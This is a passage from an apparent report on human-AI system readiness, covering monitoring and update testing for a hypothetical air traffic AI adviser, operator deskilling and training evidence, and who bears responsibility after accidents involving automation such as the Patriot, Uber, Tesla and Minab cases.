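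Other frameworks leave the operator out. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) proposes a nine-level scale on which a known weakness in the data, specification or algorithm limits the whole rating. None of its six limiting dimensions covers whether people can use the system. A panel of language models assigns the level from a written description and treats missing information as neutral. On the HFES scale, by contrast, experts must be able to answer yes to every relevant question. Treating missing information as neutral is practical for sorting research projects, the use Vasquez and colleagues tested, but it would be dangerous for the adviser because a developer could raise the rating by leaving out an unfavourable result.

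*Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) instead assesses whether an institution has the legal, technical and staffing conditions to deploy a particular AI system at a particular scale. This assessment would be a useful addition for the adviser, since a good display does not help if the employer has no one to monitor the system.

### HAISTE, the planned testing standard

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) is also planning a standard for Human-AI Systems Test and Evaluation (HAISTE). Its working group started in October 2024 and had 12 members when HFES published its *Proposed Standard* (2025) the following August. The standard would cover whether people can work with the AI, whether they notice and react properly when it is wrong, and whether its presence changes their performance in unintended ways. The outline includes methods for building scenarios, measures, training and a plan for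 testing across the HRLs.

HAISTE could therefore supply much of what the human criterion lacks. It would not supply the technical criterion, because the proposal excludes checking the AI system in isolation, as well as software security, privacy and legal compliance. HAISTE is meant as guidance for industry.

The standard is still at an early stage. The society invited organisations to sign up by September 2025 for the canvass, its formal process for reaching consensus. In spring 2026, HFES's *Technical Standards* page had only a link to the proposal for HAISTE. For now, an employer that wants to test an adviser has to choose its own methods.

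Two drafts from NIST, the US standards agency, may help with the technical criterion. One collects recommended practices for automated benchmark tests of language models and agents, and was open for comment until March 2026. The other, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method for building custom assessments and was open for comment until October.

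### Which objections testing can answer

Yalim and Handley concede that criteria such as "appropriate interpretability" and "trust calibration" have no standard measures, so two organisations could rate the same system differently. For a particular job, existing tests can solve much of this problem. Testers can assess interpretability by asking controllers to predict when the adviser's next proposal will be unsafe, and trust calibration by measuring the two rates of reliance, RAIR and RSR. *Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Fragiadakis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) offers a decision tree for choosing measures to suit the way people and AI work together. But organisations still have to agree on pass marks before they can compare ratings, and simulator tests cannot determine whether a system meets a criterion like "ethical compliance".

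Testing does not resolve the objection about cost. The two criteria require AI engineers and human factors specialists, repeated tests with users and years of monitoring, which Yalim and Handley say may be impractical for small organisations. Automated tests make the technical half cheaper, but on the human side, the test of a first wrong proposal alone would take 30 controllers off the roster for most of a day each. Browne and Bailey suggest a lighter process for low-risk AI, which is sensible for a tool that tidies recorded traffic data but not for one that proposes turns for aircraft.

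Yalim and Handley think their framework may need fundamental rethinking for language models, whose output is unpredictable and sometimes false, and whose inner workings developers often keep secret. The instructions given to a model also affect its output, and *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (2026) proposes a separate maturity scale for them. Testers can measure some of this unpredictability. Rabanser and colleagues' twelve metrics include how well a system performs when users reword a request and whether its stated confidence is higher when it succeeds than when it fails. For the human tests, the team can record a wrong answer and replay it to every controller so that they all face the same error.

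No test can cover everything a controller might type, but the employer can narrow what the rating covers. Vasquez and colleagues rate a system across the range of tasks its developers claim it can handle, so a system that works only on a narrow task gets a lower level if its developers claim more. A conversational adviser could reach level 6 for proposing turns and altitude changes, while the employer blocks questions about fuel or weather until someone has tested the system on those too.

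Systems of several agents are harder to rate because agents that each pass their own tests can still work against each other. For example, an agent that resolves conflicts might turn an aircraft away from a conflict, and an agent that orders aircraft for landing might turn it back. Vasquez and colleagues rate a system at the level of its weakest part, which would miss this problem because neither agent is weak. Testers can observe controllers using the whole system, but five agents can interact in 26 different groups of two or more, and changing one agent affects 15 of those groups. Current methods can therefore test a fixed set of agents on a limited task, but not a set that changes from day to day.

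Yalim and Handley also acknowledge that they have no evidence that the framework reduces errors or saves money, and testing one adviser can't provide it.

They add that complacency may develop only after a system has been in use for some time, so the planned checks could miss it. For example, a controller who rejected the wrong proposal in the simulator in March may have stopped comparing heights by November.

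## Keeping a fielded system ready: monitoring, model updates and operators' skills

An AI adviser that passed every test can become unsafe to use within months, even if nobody at the control centre has decided to change anything. Controllers can become complacent, traffic patterns shift, experienced controllers retire, and those who remain get less practice at solving conflicts alone. The developer may also send several updates. The employer therefore has to keep checking whether the test results still hold.

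### How readiness slips

AI systems often perform worse when their input data stop resembling their training data. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this change in the data dataset shift and traces it to changes in technology, in the population or environment, and in people's behaviour. All of these could affect the invented air traffic adviser. A new radar might report heights in a different format, or an airline might buy aircraft that climb faster than any in the training data. After a widely reported injury in turbulence, pilots might start asking for more detours.

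Users may not notice the decline. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that hospitals were already using when it did poorly in an outside evaluation, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Routine use had not revealed the problem. A controller would have the same difficulty. If the adviser's error rate doubled to 4%, a wrong proposal would appear about every four hours instead of every eight, and the controller would have to recognise most of the wrong proposals to notice the change.

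The staff change too. If 15% of controllers leave each year, after three years about 39% of those on duty will have arrived since the approval tests, and some may never have worked without the adviser. Yalim and Handley want organisations to revise readiness ratings not only when the software changes but also when roles or ways of working do.

### What to log

Level 9 of the human readiness scale requires monitoring, but the employer has to decide what to record. For each proposal, a useful log would include the software version, the weather, the number of open alerts, what the controller did and how long it took. It would also include whether the proposal was right, which is harder to establish. The employer can replay each conflict in a simulator to see whether the proposed turn would have kept the aircraft apart. Accepted proposals need this check too, because a bad turn can end safely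 by luck.

The thresholds in this table are invented.

| Measure | What triggers an investigation | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's error rate | Above 2% overall, or 5% in any one kind of weather | Conditions have drifted, or an update has a fault |
| Agreement rate | Higher than the adviser's accuracy | Controllers are accepting wrong proposals |
| Time from alert to acceptance | Median falls by a third | Controllers are checking less, or have got faster |
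| Rejections of right proposals | Twice the rate in the approval test | Controllers trust the adviser too little |
| Seeded errors in the simulator | Controllers miss 7 or more out of 30 | Controllers are checking less, or checking the wrong things |
| Conflicts solved without the adviser | Fewer than before the adviser arrived | Skills are fading |

The last measure needs a baseline, which can only be collected before the adviser is introduced. A European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy position statement by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, recommends measuring doctors' performance before, during and after the introduction of AI. It adds that a hospital may consider withdrawing an AI that has unwanted effects.

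### When agreement rises from 92% to 99%

Suppose the adviser stays 98% accurate, while the share of proposals that controllers accept unchanged rises from 92% to 99% over a year. Out of 1,000 proposals, 20 are wrong. Controllers used to change or reject 80 and now change or reject 10, so they now accept at least 10 wrong proposals.

Ten rejections cannot cover 20 wrong proposals, so controllers must now be accepting at least ten of them. In general, when agreement is higher than accuracy, the difference is the smallest possible share of proposals that were wrong and still accepted:

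99% − 98% = 1% of all proposals, or half of the wrong ones

At six alerts an hour, that is at least one wrong instruction every 17 hours.

The figures do not prove that controllers have become worse at catching errors. The table shows two centres with identical agreement rates.

| Per 1,000 proposals | Agreement | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
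| Centre A, first month | 92% | 18 | 62 | 2 |
| Centre A, a year later | 99% | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Centre B, first month | 92% | 5 | 75 | 15 |
| Centre B, a year later | 99% | 9 | 1 | 11 |

Only the replays show the difference between the two centres. Controllers at centre A have largely stopped catching errors, while those at centre B catch more than they did and have almost stopped rejecting good advice, although they still miss over half of the errors.

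The calculation also depends on the adviser being 98% accurate on these proposals. By chance alone, a batch of 1,000 could easily contain anywhere from 11 to 29 wrong ones, and an accuracy figure from last year's tests may no longer apply.

### How often to seed errors

The log contains few errors, so the employer also needs to add some deliberately. For the adviser, these have to go into simulator sessions, because in live traffic the controller would radio the instruction and the pilots would start turning. A hospital has more freedom, since it could mix old scans with known answers into a radiologist's list and remove them before anyone acted on the results.

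A workable routine would be to pick 30 controllers at random each quarter and give each of them one wrong proposal, unannounced, during ordinary simulator practice. Seven or more misses would raise an alarm. If controllers normally miss 10% of errors, this threshold would cause a false alarm in only about one round in 40. If the miss rate had risen to 30%, it would detect the change about 84% of the time. In a centre with 100 controllers, each would be tested about once every ten months. More frequent tests would detect a decline sooner, but controllers would come to expect an error whenever they entered the simulator.

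### How a better model can make the team worse

Operators learn where a system tends to fail and check it more carefully there, but an update can make that knowledge useless. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a 95% accurate system's predictions for elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a 98% accurate system that makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor still trusts its predictions for them.

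In a test of the idea, online workers had to decide whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Accepting right advice earned four cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Workers could also have the answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Accepting all the advice would earn nothing on average, so workers made money only by learning when the AI was wrong, for example on blue squares.

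Halfway through 150 rounds, the AI became 85% accurate. Workers did better when its remaining errors were only some of those it had made before, such as errors on small blue squares. When the more accurate version made new kinds of error, they did worse than workers whose AI had not changed. Workers in this simple game could not judge the objects themselves. Controllers can check a proposal against the radar, so the effect on them may be smaller. Hatherley notes that performance recovers once people have learned the new error pattern, but that the weeks before then could be dangerous.

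Bansal and colleagues also proposed a compatibility score for updates:

C = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors, which are errors on cases the old version got right. When models that predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital were retrained, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, although every new model was better overall. The retraining increased the number of training examples from 200 to 5,000, so a routine update would probably change less. Developers can raise the score by penalizing new errors during training. A moderate penalty reduced accuracy only a little, but a heavy one reduced it more.

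For a very accurate system, the score can be high even when an update lets more errors past its operators. Suppose the old adviser made 20 errors in 1,000 conflicts, all in storms, and controllers who had learned to be careful in storms caught 16. An update makes only ten errors, all involving aircraft descending to land, where nobody expects them, and controllers catch two. The update gets right 970 of the 980 conflicts that the old version got right, so it scores 0.99. The error rate has halved, but the number of errors controllers miss has doubled from four to eight. The developer should therefore also report how many of the new version's errors are new and what they have in common.

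Later work has tried to reduce the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) fitted updates to individual users, which improved the trade-off by about 20% on average and by far more for some users. This would suit a personal assistant better than a control room, where a controller taking over a colleague's position would have to work with a system that behaves differently from their own. Hatherley describes a similar problem for a doctor working at two hospitals, where separately updated copies of the same system give different diagnoses for the same symptoms.

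Telling users that a model has been updated is of limited help, because they still do not know where its errors now occur. Employers also cannot count on users to notice a bad update. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

### Which updates need new human testing

Yalim and Handley want organisations to repeat the readiness checks at every significant update, but they acknowledge that "significant" is subjective. A change in accuracy is a poor guide, since the harmful update in the example halved the error rate. A better rule is to repeat human testing if an update changes what operators must notice, know or do to catch an error.

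To apply the rule, the developer runs the old and new versions on the same recorded conflicts and compares their proposals.

| What the update changes | What the employer does before using it |
|---|---|
| Nothing the controller would see: same proposals, timing and display | Technical tests only |
| Proposals differ, but the new version makes no new errors | Briefing and a short simulator session; closer monitoring for a month |
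| New errors, even if there are fewer in total | Full test with controllers, with the new errors seeded |
| The display, the warning time or the way controllers respond | Full test with controllers |
| The adviser's tasks, its authority or the conditions for its use | New division of tasks and duties, then a full test |

If 5,000 recorded conflicts reveal no new errors, the true rate of new errors is probably below 0.06%, provided the recordings resemble current traffic. The second row still requires monitoring because controllers may check less as errors become rarer.

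Each update must be compared with the version that controllers last tested, not with the previous release. Otherwise, ten updates could each pass as minor but together change the system's advice substantially. The employer should also repeat the full test at fixed intervals, perhaps every two years, because controllers change even when the software does not.

The rule requires separate releases that somebody can test, so it cannot work for a system that retrains itself continuously or for an adviser built on a language model that its supplier can change without notice. The employer would need a contract that fixes the version. It would also need the right to go back to the previous version, although controllers who had adapted to the new one would then have to readjust.

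### Whether people lose skill

The best-known evidence on AI and loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began in late 2021 to use AI to highlight possible growths. The AI was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

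Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

The study was observational, however, and the centres became busier at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors or a different mix of patients could have lowered the detection rate. The mix is hard to check because the reason for the examination was unknown for over a third of patients. Detection rates also fell the most at the centres where they were highest at the start, as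 would happen if those rates had been high partly by chance.

Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had previously found without it. Either the AI offset only half of a real decline, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy did not change.

If the decline was real, the doctors, who were still using AI on other days, may have looked less carefully without it rather than lost skill. Practice would help someone who can no longer recognise an adenoma, but might do little for someone who has stopped searching for one.

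*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
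|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it, but the trial does not rule out a substantial loss. The experienced doctors' results are uncertain enough to be consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were learning their job over those two years, which could have hidden a loss.

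Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, and that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) makes this explanation less convincing. Half of the examination rooms at one Japanese centre had AI for three years, and detection in the other rooms did not decline, although ordinary improvement over that time could have masked some harm.

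Together, these studies make it plausible that unaided performance drops during regular AI use, but they do not prove it, and they offer no good evidence of lasting damage. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in random order.

Research on pilots draws on a much longer history of automation. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) measured how precisely 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots and found that their hand-flying skills were mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally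 handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display.

The second finding matters more for the adviser because a controller's work is mostly thinking. After a year of using the adviser, a controller may still give clear instructions but take longer to see which two aircraft in a crowded sector will conflict.

### What practice without the AI preserves, and what it costs

Practice without the adviser can keep controllers used to finding conflicts, working out solutions and judging how long they have. It also lets the employer measure their unaided skill. It does little to teach them to spot a bad proposal, which needs separate practice with the adviser on. It cannot preserve a skill that someone never had, so new controllers need to learn to solve conflicts alone at some point. It is less clear whether they should do so before they train with the adviser. *The implementation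 of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results in later colonoscopies from doctors who had trained with AI, but it covered only six doctors.

Simulator practice takes staff time. If a centre has 100 controllers who each work 130 hours a month and spend four of those hours in the simulator, it needs about three extra controllers to cover the time.

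Practice in live traffic needs fewer extra staff but carries more risk. In the earlier invented example, controllers handle 3% of conflicts badly when working alone and about 0.9% with the adviser. Switching the adviser off for one conflict in twenty would cause about one extra bad outcome per 1,000 conflicts. The employer could avoid much of this added risk by having the adviser warn controllers only when it predicts that their own solution would fail. This approach suits quiet periods with one alert open at a time.

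Nobody has established how often controllers would need such practice. The employer could start with monthly sessions, test unaided performance every quarter, and lengthen the interval only if results hold steady.

### Preparing the operators

*Cognitive Readiness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Tremblay, de Hemptinne and colleagues, 2026) reviews 192 articles on what people need to work well with AI. Cognitive readiness describes people, unlike the human readiness scale. The review identifies three team competences (communication, coordination and adaptability) and two capacities for regulating one's own judgement: trust calibration and metacognitive awareness, which means knowing how reliable one's own thinking is. The table applies these competences and capacities to the adviser.

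| Competence | How to train it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Scenarios where a clearance that nobody entered leads to a bad proposal | Share of clearances entered promptly |
| Coordination | Handing tasks over in the middle of a conflict | Pause the simulation and ask who is doing what |
| Adaptability | Unannounced shutdowns and double alerts | Time taken to regain the full picture |
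| Trust calibration | Feedback on the adviser's record in different weather | Compare expected with actual error rates |
| Metacognitive awareness | Controllers rate their confidence before learning the result | Whether they are more confident when they are right |

The review considers the last two especially important but says that researchers have not yet made them fully measurable. It finds cross-training promising, though the studies vary too much for firm conclusions. In a human team, cross-training means practising a colleague's job. To do the same with the adviser, a controller could spend an hour proposing solutions from only the data it receives, without hearing the radio. If the controller missed a climb that a pilot had just been cleared to make, they would have a good idea of when the adviser is likely to miss one.

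Early guidance also seems to help. In *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, Lange, Zhang and colleagues found that people worked with an AI on a logistics task much more robustly if instructors first guided them in using it than if they learned at their own pace. Participants were new to both the task and the AI, so the result applies better to trainees than to experienced controllers.

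Professional bodies have begun to add such training to their standards. The endoscopy curriculum requires basic competence in the procedure, an understanding of how AI works and fails, and hands-on practice with approved systems. At least 90% of voters supported each of its six statements. But Mori and colleagues acknowledge that no study has tested training in how to interact with AI, in endoscopy or elsewhere, so the curriculum rests on expert opinion.

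The employer's training records should also show which version of the adviser each controller has used. A controller who returns from a long leave may have missed two updates, so they should work with the current version in the simulator before using it with real aircraft.

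## Who answers after an accident

A responsibility table drawn up before operation does not decide who is blamed for an accident. Safety investigators look for causes, prosecutors look for anyone who broke the law, and civil juries decide who should pay, so one accident can produce several different findings.

### The Patriot losses, 2003

The Patriot is a US air-defence system whose computer classifies what its radar detects. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both airmen. The computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew believed it was heading for them.

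According to the UK Ministry of Defence's Board of Inquiry (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the standard electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The crew's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace. Their training had covered generic threats, with little on recognising false alarms. They could have held fire, and the board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed, but waiting is hard for people who think a missile is about to hit them.

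On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had reported as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot, Nathan White. In 2005, a US Defense Science Board task force that reviewed the Patriot's performance found that the system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control.

The three airmen suffered the worst consequences. In both reviews, most of the criticism concerned identification, communications, training and the way the system operated. There is no public record of either crew being criminally prosecuted.

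### The Uber test car, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash (2019). The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier path, so it failed to predict that she would walk in front of the car. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid braking for false alarms, which left 0.2 seconds for the car to respond.

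The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, therefore got no useful warning, but she could have watched the road and steered or braked. She was looking down for most of the last six seconds. The board found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Police said she was streaming a television show. Her defence said she was only listening to it and was looking at work messages.

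The board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the staff in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the drivers, but managers rarely looked at the footage.

Only the driver faced criminal charges, however. In 2019, prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for charging Uber, which had already settled with Herzberg's family. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

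### The Tesla verdict, 2025

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. These details come from 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the car site Electrek.

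Autopilot could steer and hold a speed, but the driver had to supervise it. McGee also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. He could have seen the junction by looking up. It is harder to say what he could have known about the system, because he testified that he expected the car to brake for obstacles. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that the victims' side argues to the appeal court that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash.

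In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to the driver, McGee, who had settled separately with the plaintiffs. The jury still held Tesla liable for about $243 million, made up of about $43 million for its share of compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages, which applied only to Tesla.

Tesla has appealed, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not any defect, and as of 9 November 2026 it was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the award or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. On the figures above, that limit would reduce the total from $243 million to about $172 million.

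The other briefs are about incentives. A manufacturers' association argues that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both groups have an obvious interest in the outcome. The manufacturers' argument is weaker where a company can foresee the recklessness and cheaply design against it, and much of the disagreement is about whether companies can do so.

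### The Minab strike, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings as of 26 November. Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

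#### What is established

The strike killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children, though there is no final count. The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) describes commercial satellite images showing that walls and separate entrances divided the building from the base by 2017, and that it had a soccer pitch and play markings by 2018. US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting and command platform, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

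US responsibility for the attack is well supported, but the United States has not admitted it. According to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), a UN mission saw "reasonable grounds" for treating this strike and others as indiscriminate, and therefore as a US war crime. The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. Its report is not legally binding, and the US State Department rejects it (Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

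#### What is reported

Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that many smaller failures added up. The site went into Maven still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists took several minutes instead of the hours it used to take staff. Some staff relied too much on Maven's AI, and some expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why.

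The reported warning came from an analyst who noted changes at the site in 2019. The analyst used a tool with no link to the official targeting database, and later reviews of the building did not correct the entry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The remark never reached commanders, so they could not have ignored it, although press accounts speak of "ignored warnings".

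The officials also pointed to staffing at US Central Command, whose team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the site. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the strategy behind such teams dated from 2022 and that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Whether a review would have caught the error is unknown.

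The UN mission gives a somewhat different account, in which the United States relied on intelligence, which it failed to verify, that a senior Iranian commander was at the site (The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). Both accounts could be true, but in each a different office made the decisive mistake.

Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This is compatible with the officials' account, because software can meet its contract while its users rely on a check it never performed. A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir has since added a function that looks for such inconsistencies. That suggests the check was feasible, but it does not show that Palantir had a duty to provide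 it before the strike.

#### Who has answered for it

So far, nobody has done so in public. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to get to the truth and share it (Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026)). The investigators submitted their report in April. In the autumn, Hegseth's advisers told staff that they intended to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completing it, but that deadline will have little effect if the Pentagon can keep calling the report unfinished.

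### Whether operators absorb the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that operators with limited control over an automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Her main examples were Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft whose behaviour they did not understand, and public accounts concentrated on their mistakes.

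The claim holds in a particular case only if the operator had little influence over the failure and took most of the blame.

| Case | Could the operator have prevented it? | Who took the blame? |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Only by holding fire, with a minute to decide and the wrong classification on the screen | Mainly the system, its procedures and the training |
| Uber | Probably, by watching the road | The driver in criminal court; the driver and Uber in the safety report |
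| Tesla | Yes, by watching the road | The driver for 67%; Tesla for 33% and all the punitive damages |
| Minab | Unclear, and probably different for each person involved | Nobody by name |

None of the four cases clearly meets both conditions. The Patriot crews are the best example of operators with little real control, yet the inquiries largely spared them. This may be because they believed they were firing in self-defence, a protection that a civilian test driver does not have.

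The Uber crash comes closest to fitting Elish's view, and she discussed it herself. A defender of her view could point out that people cannot watch an uneventful scene for long, that Uber left one person alone to do it, and that nobody checked how drivers were coping. These points support blaming Uber more, but they do less to clear the driver, because using a phone throughout a trip is more of a choice than losing attention after half an hour. A weaker version of Elish's claim still holds. The safety board named several contributors, but the criminal courts punished only the driver, who had the least say in how Uber ran its tests.

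The type of proceeding probably explains part of this. A civil jury can divide fault by percentages, as the Florida jury did. A criminal court judges whoever the prosecutor has charged, and it is much easier to prove that a driver looked at a phone than that a company's safety culture amounted to a crime.

The Tesla case fits worst, because McGee had a great deal of control and the technology's maker was not protected. It is not yet clear whether Minab will fit. The anonymous accounts spread the fault across many offices, but a published summary could easily reduce the explanation to "staff relied too much on the AI." The staff would then be held responsible for a disconnected database and a review team that had only one member.

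Four famous accidents cannot show how often operators take too much blame, but *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) offers some broader evidence. People given descriptions of crashes in which a driver and an automated car shared control blamed the driver more than the car when both had made errors. Survey answers are very different from legal verdicts, but these suggest that the tendency Elish described exists even among people with no company to protect.

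### Whether anybody can be responsible

If operators sometimes have too little control to deserve the blame, it may seem obvious that somebody else must deserve it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias denied this in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and have enough control over it.
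2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The operator is responsible if the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.
3. A machine that learns during use changes how it behaves, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can fully predict or control it.
4. Such a machine can therefore cause harm for which neither of them is responsible.
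5. The machine cannot be responsible either.
6. So nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harm, and society will probably accept this because the machines are too useful to give up.

The first premise is plausible for moral blame but much less so for liability, since a dog owner may have to pay for a bite that nobody could have predicted. The third premise covers fewer cases than it seems to. The evidence does not point to something the system had learned during use in any of the four cases. People wrote the Patriot's classification rules and Uber's one-second delay, and the reported error at Minab was an old database entry. However, many current AI models are hard to predict even when they stop learning before release, so a version of the premise applies to them too.

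#### Designers and employers remain answerable

Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), replied that a gap is not inevitable, because people decide how to build such machines and how to divide responsibility for them. Releasing a machine that nobody can fully predict is one of those decisions. The developer of the hypothetical air traffic adviser knows that about one in fifty of the adviser's turns will be wrong, even though it cannot foresee which ones.

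Matthias could answer that this makes the developer responsible for taking a risk, and that if the risk was reasonable and everybody was careful, nobody is to blame for the resulting death. That seems correct, but it is equally true of a vaccine with a rare side effect, and societies deal with such side effects by testing, warning and compensating, without needing a culprit each time. In war, the duty is also clearer than the argument suggests. As Human Rights Watch points out in its account of Minab, an attacking force must do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military, and this applies even when it uses an unpredictable tool.

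#### Several gaps

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the phrase "responsibility gap" covers four separate problems. The examples and remedies in the table are illustrations.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame or punishment | A careful controller accepts a bad turn that no reasonable check would have caught | Compensation that does not depend on fault |
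| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions to those affected | A controller cannot say why the adviser's turn looked right | Displays and training that make the advice understandable |
| Public accountability | Officials who explain their decisions to the public | The unreleased Minab report | Compulsory disclosure and independent inquiries |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and can carry it out | Staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence | Assigning the check to a named person with the time to do it |

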